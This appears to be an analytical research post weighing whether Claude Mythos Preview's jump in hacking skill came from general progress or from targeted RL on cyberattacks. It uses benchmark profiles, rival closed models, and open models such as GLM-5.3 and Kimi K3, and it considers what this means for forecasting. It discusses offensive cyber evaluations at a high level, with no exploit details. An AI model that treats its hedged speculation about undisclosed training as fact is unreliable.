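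Millidge thinks most of Mythos Preview's leap in hacking came from RL on cyberattacks. He also thinks the model is much larger than earlier ones and that the extra pretraining brought broad but modest gains. He calls his view "highly speculative" and says he has no inside information.

He gives several reasons. Hacking suits RL because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and plenty of software is freely available to practise on. Anthropic already had isolated environments where its models learned programming by RL. It had also tested earlier models' hacking skills for safety reasons, and could have turned those tests into training tasks. He also argues that a large jump in one skill usually comes from training aimed at it, as happened with mathematics and programming competitions.

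These are good reasons to think that direct training would have been easy and effective, but they are not evidence that Anthropic did it. Anthropic's researchers are in a much better position to know what the training included, so their statement should count for more on the points it covers. It would be hard to reconcile with a large programme of RL on attacks, but Anthropic could have done a good deal of training on security repairs without contradicting it.

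The two accounts also overlap. RL on programming tasks can produce general improvements in code and autonomy, so Anthropic's account doesn't require the skill to have come from pretraining. The disagreement is over whether the RL tasks included many attacks.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If general progress produced the skill | If direct training produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Score profile | Hacking is about as far ahead of its trend as other abilities | Hacking is much further ahead than other abilities |
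| Rival models | Rivals with similar general ability hack about as well, whatever their training | Rivals hack well only if their developers trained them to |
| Smaller or older models given similar training | They improve little until their general ability improves | They catch up quickly |

Millidge bases his case partly on Anthropic's results, which he reads as showing huge gains in hacking, substantial gains in programming and smaller gains in most other areas.

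However, raw scores can make an even improvement across skills look uneven, because small gains in reliability compound over a long attack. If general progress raised the success rate of each of 20 steps from 75% to 95%, the share of working exploits would rise from 0.3% to 36%. General progress could therefore raise the number of Firefox exploits from two to 181 without any training in hacking.

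Comparing each ability with its own past trend is fairer. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on LessWrong, uses an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. That would put Mythos Preview at least four months ahead of trend in general ability. Its lead in hacking was about seven months, but the interval of 3 to 13 months is too wide to show that this lead was larger than the general one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, attributes the general jump to the model's size. If size improved all abilities together, the jump in hacking may need no separate explanation.

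AISI's figures on the length of tasks that models can complete are harder to interpret. Before Mythos Preview, that length had been doubling every 4.7 months for cyber tasks and every 4.2 months for software tasks in general, which the research non-profit METR tested, so the two skills were improving at similar rates. Adding Mythos Preview changed METR's figure only to 4 months, whereas AISI says the model substantially exceeded the cyber trend. The difference slightly favours Millidge, but Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so AISI could not measure how far beyond the trend it was.

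The profile supports Millidge less than he thought. Hacking probably did improve most in raw scores, as he claimed, but the same pattern would appear if general progress had made the model capable enough for long attacks to start working.

### Rival models

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Epoch AI found that this early version performed very similarly to GPT-5.5 across cyber benchmarks, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Mythos Preview therefore improved considerably late in its training, presumably after most or all of its pretraining. This supports Millidge's view that post-training mattered a great deal, but doesn't show which tasks the post-training included.

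OpenAI has said more than Anthropic about direct training. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as the first model it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. SecurityBrief Asia also reports this training. So at least one of the models that passed OpenAI's cyber ranges after gpt-oss had failed them was partly a specialist. This also casts doubt on Millidge's suggestion that Mythos Preview was probably the first model a developer seriously trained in this area, although finding flaws is only part of an attack.

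Direct training did not put GPT-5.3-Codex clearly ahead of its rivals. AISI treats it and Opus 4.6 as the most capable cyber models of February 2026, and the two scored similarly on AISI's shorter tasks. This would be good evidence for Anthropic's account if Opus 4.6 had received no such training, but Anthropic's statement covers only Mythos Preview.

Comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 doesn't settle which account is right, for the same reason. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on hacking and Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on it, then general progress produced at least as much hacking skill as direct training did. If both companies trained their models on hacking, the similar results show only that such training works.

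Other developers soon caught up. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that by the summer of 2026 four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. On ExploitBench, the leading models could by then run code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, almost as many as Mythos Preview had in May. Both accounts of the skill's origin can explain this. General progress at several companies could have produced it, but so could a rush to add hacking tasks to training once Mythos Preview had shown that the skill was within reach, a competition Millidge warned of.

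### Open models and the effect of more training

Open models are a better test because developers disclose more about some of them and outsiders can compare them more freely. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and like Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the simulated networks.

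GLM-5.2 lagged about as much in hacking as it did in general. CAISI (2026) judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. This fits Anthropic's account, in which hacking skill follows general ability. But GLM-5.2 was level with models that came before Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that the estimated lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the later jump.

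GLM-5.2 also tended to fail at the parts of long attacks that require persistence. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from that result whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

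Z.ai's next model comes closest to the experiment needed to test Millidge's account. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, states that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training. A larger model or more pretraining therefore can't explain the improvement. The description also gives scores for another Chinese open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and for two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

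| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

On ExploitBench, post-training alone closed more than half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5. Z.ai announced the resulting model, GLM-5.3, about four months after Mythos Preview. Millidge had predicted that existing open base models would probably match Mythos Preview's hacking skill within a year. GLM-5.3 has not done so yet, but it is closer than one would expect if the skill required a new, larger base model.

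Kimi K3 fits Anthropic's account least well. It programs about as well as GLM-5.3 on these tests and nearly as well as the closed models, but it is far behind all three at writing exploits. The joint assessment also found that it never managed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws. The general ability these programming tests measure is evidently not enough. GLM-5.3 may have gained what Kimi K3 lacks from specialised training, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

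Kimi K3's weakness has other possible explanations. Scores on Terminal Bench 2.1 are close to the maximum, so the benchmark may not show differences between the models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be responsible. A model trained on a stronger model's answers could learn much of its programming ability but little of its exploit writing, if the stronger model's safeguards blocked most requests for exploits.

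GLM-5.3 also made gains outside security similar to those in exploit writing. Its score more than doubled on a benchmark of very long programming tasks (19.4% to 42.5%) and rose sixfold on a harder version of Terminal Bench (4.6% to 28.3%). Its hacking may have improved because it became better at long tasks in general.

Z.ai calls the cyber skill "emergent". KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model, and that the skill appeared as RL covered longer and more varied software work. This doesn't necessarily contradict Axios. A developer can include some cyber tasks in a broad training mix, be surprised by how fast the skill grows and sincerely call it emergent. Carlini and colleagues' phrase "did not explicitly train" could describe a similar situation, though nothing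 published shows that it does.

Z.ai reported the ExploitBench score of 54.4% itself. Its scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with the government institutes' results, which suggests it ran the test properly. Z.ai's first place on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI believes models already score about as high as they can on that benchmark.

A few hundred hacking exercises did almost nothing for gpt-oss. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on a larger and more varied set of environments than it had used for GLM-5.2. The contrast suggests that direct training must be extensive to improve hacking skill, though Z.ai has not disclosed what share of the environments involved security.

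A developer could settle the question for its own model by running post-training twice from the same base model, once with every security task removed. If the model trained without those tasks wrote exploits nearly as well, general progress would explain the skill. Nobody has published such a test. On the present evidence, Anthropic's account could be accurate as worded. Millidge is probably right that targeted post-training can now produce a jump of this kind, but results from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can't establish how Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview.

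### What follows if frontier skills are partly trained in

If developers deliberately train a skill such as hacking into their frontier models, a researcher who trains a model on hacking today is running a smaller version of what the developer is likely to do. This reduces the problem of construct validity that König and colleagues describe, but only if the methods are alike. RL across many kinds of software, starting from a model that already works well on long tasks, would be a much better guide to later frontier models than brief fine-tuning on one kind of flaw.

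Forecasts of timing would then depend heavily on what developers choose to train. Suppose general progress would bring a certain skill in 24 months, but a developer who trained for it now could have it in 6. If each of five leading developers has an independent 20% chance of training for it now, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A forecaster who considered only general progress would say 24 months, although 6 is twice as likely. Information about the developers' plans might correct this error, but better estimates of how scores rise with scale would not.

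Some of that information is public. OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities, and Z.ai now offers to scan open-source projects for flaws, which gives it a reason to keep improving that skill. For skills that developers try to keep out of their models, such as those needed to make biological weapons, it is more reasonable for a forecast to assume no targeted training.

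The two accounts also imply different amounts of warning. If general progress produced Mythos Preview's skill, a developer that avoids training on attacks will still get a model that can carry them out, but the trend in general ability should give some warning. If direct training produced it, a model's hacking skill could rise sharply during a few weeks of post-training while its general benchmark scores barely change. Forecasters would then learn more from an existing model trained intensively on realistic cyber tasks than from the trend in general benchmarks.
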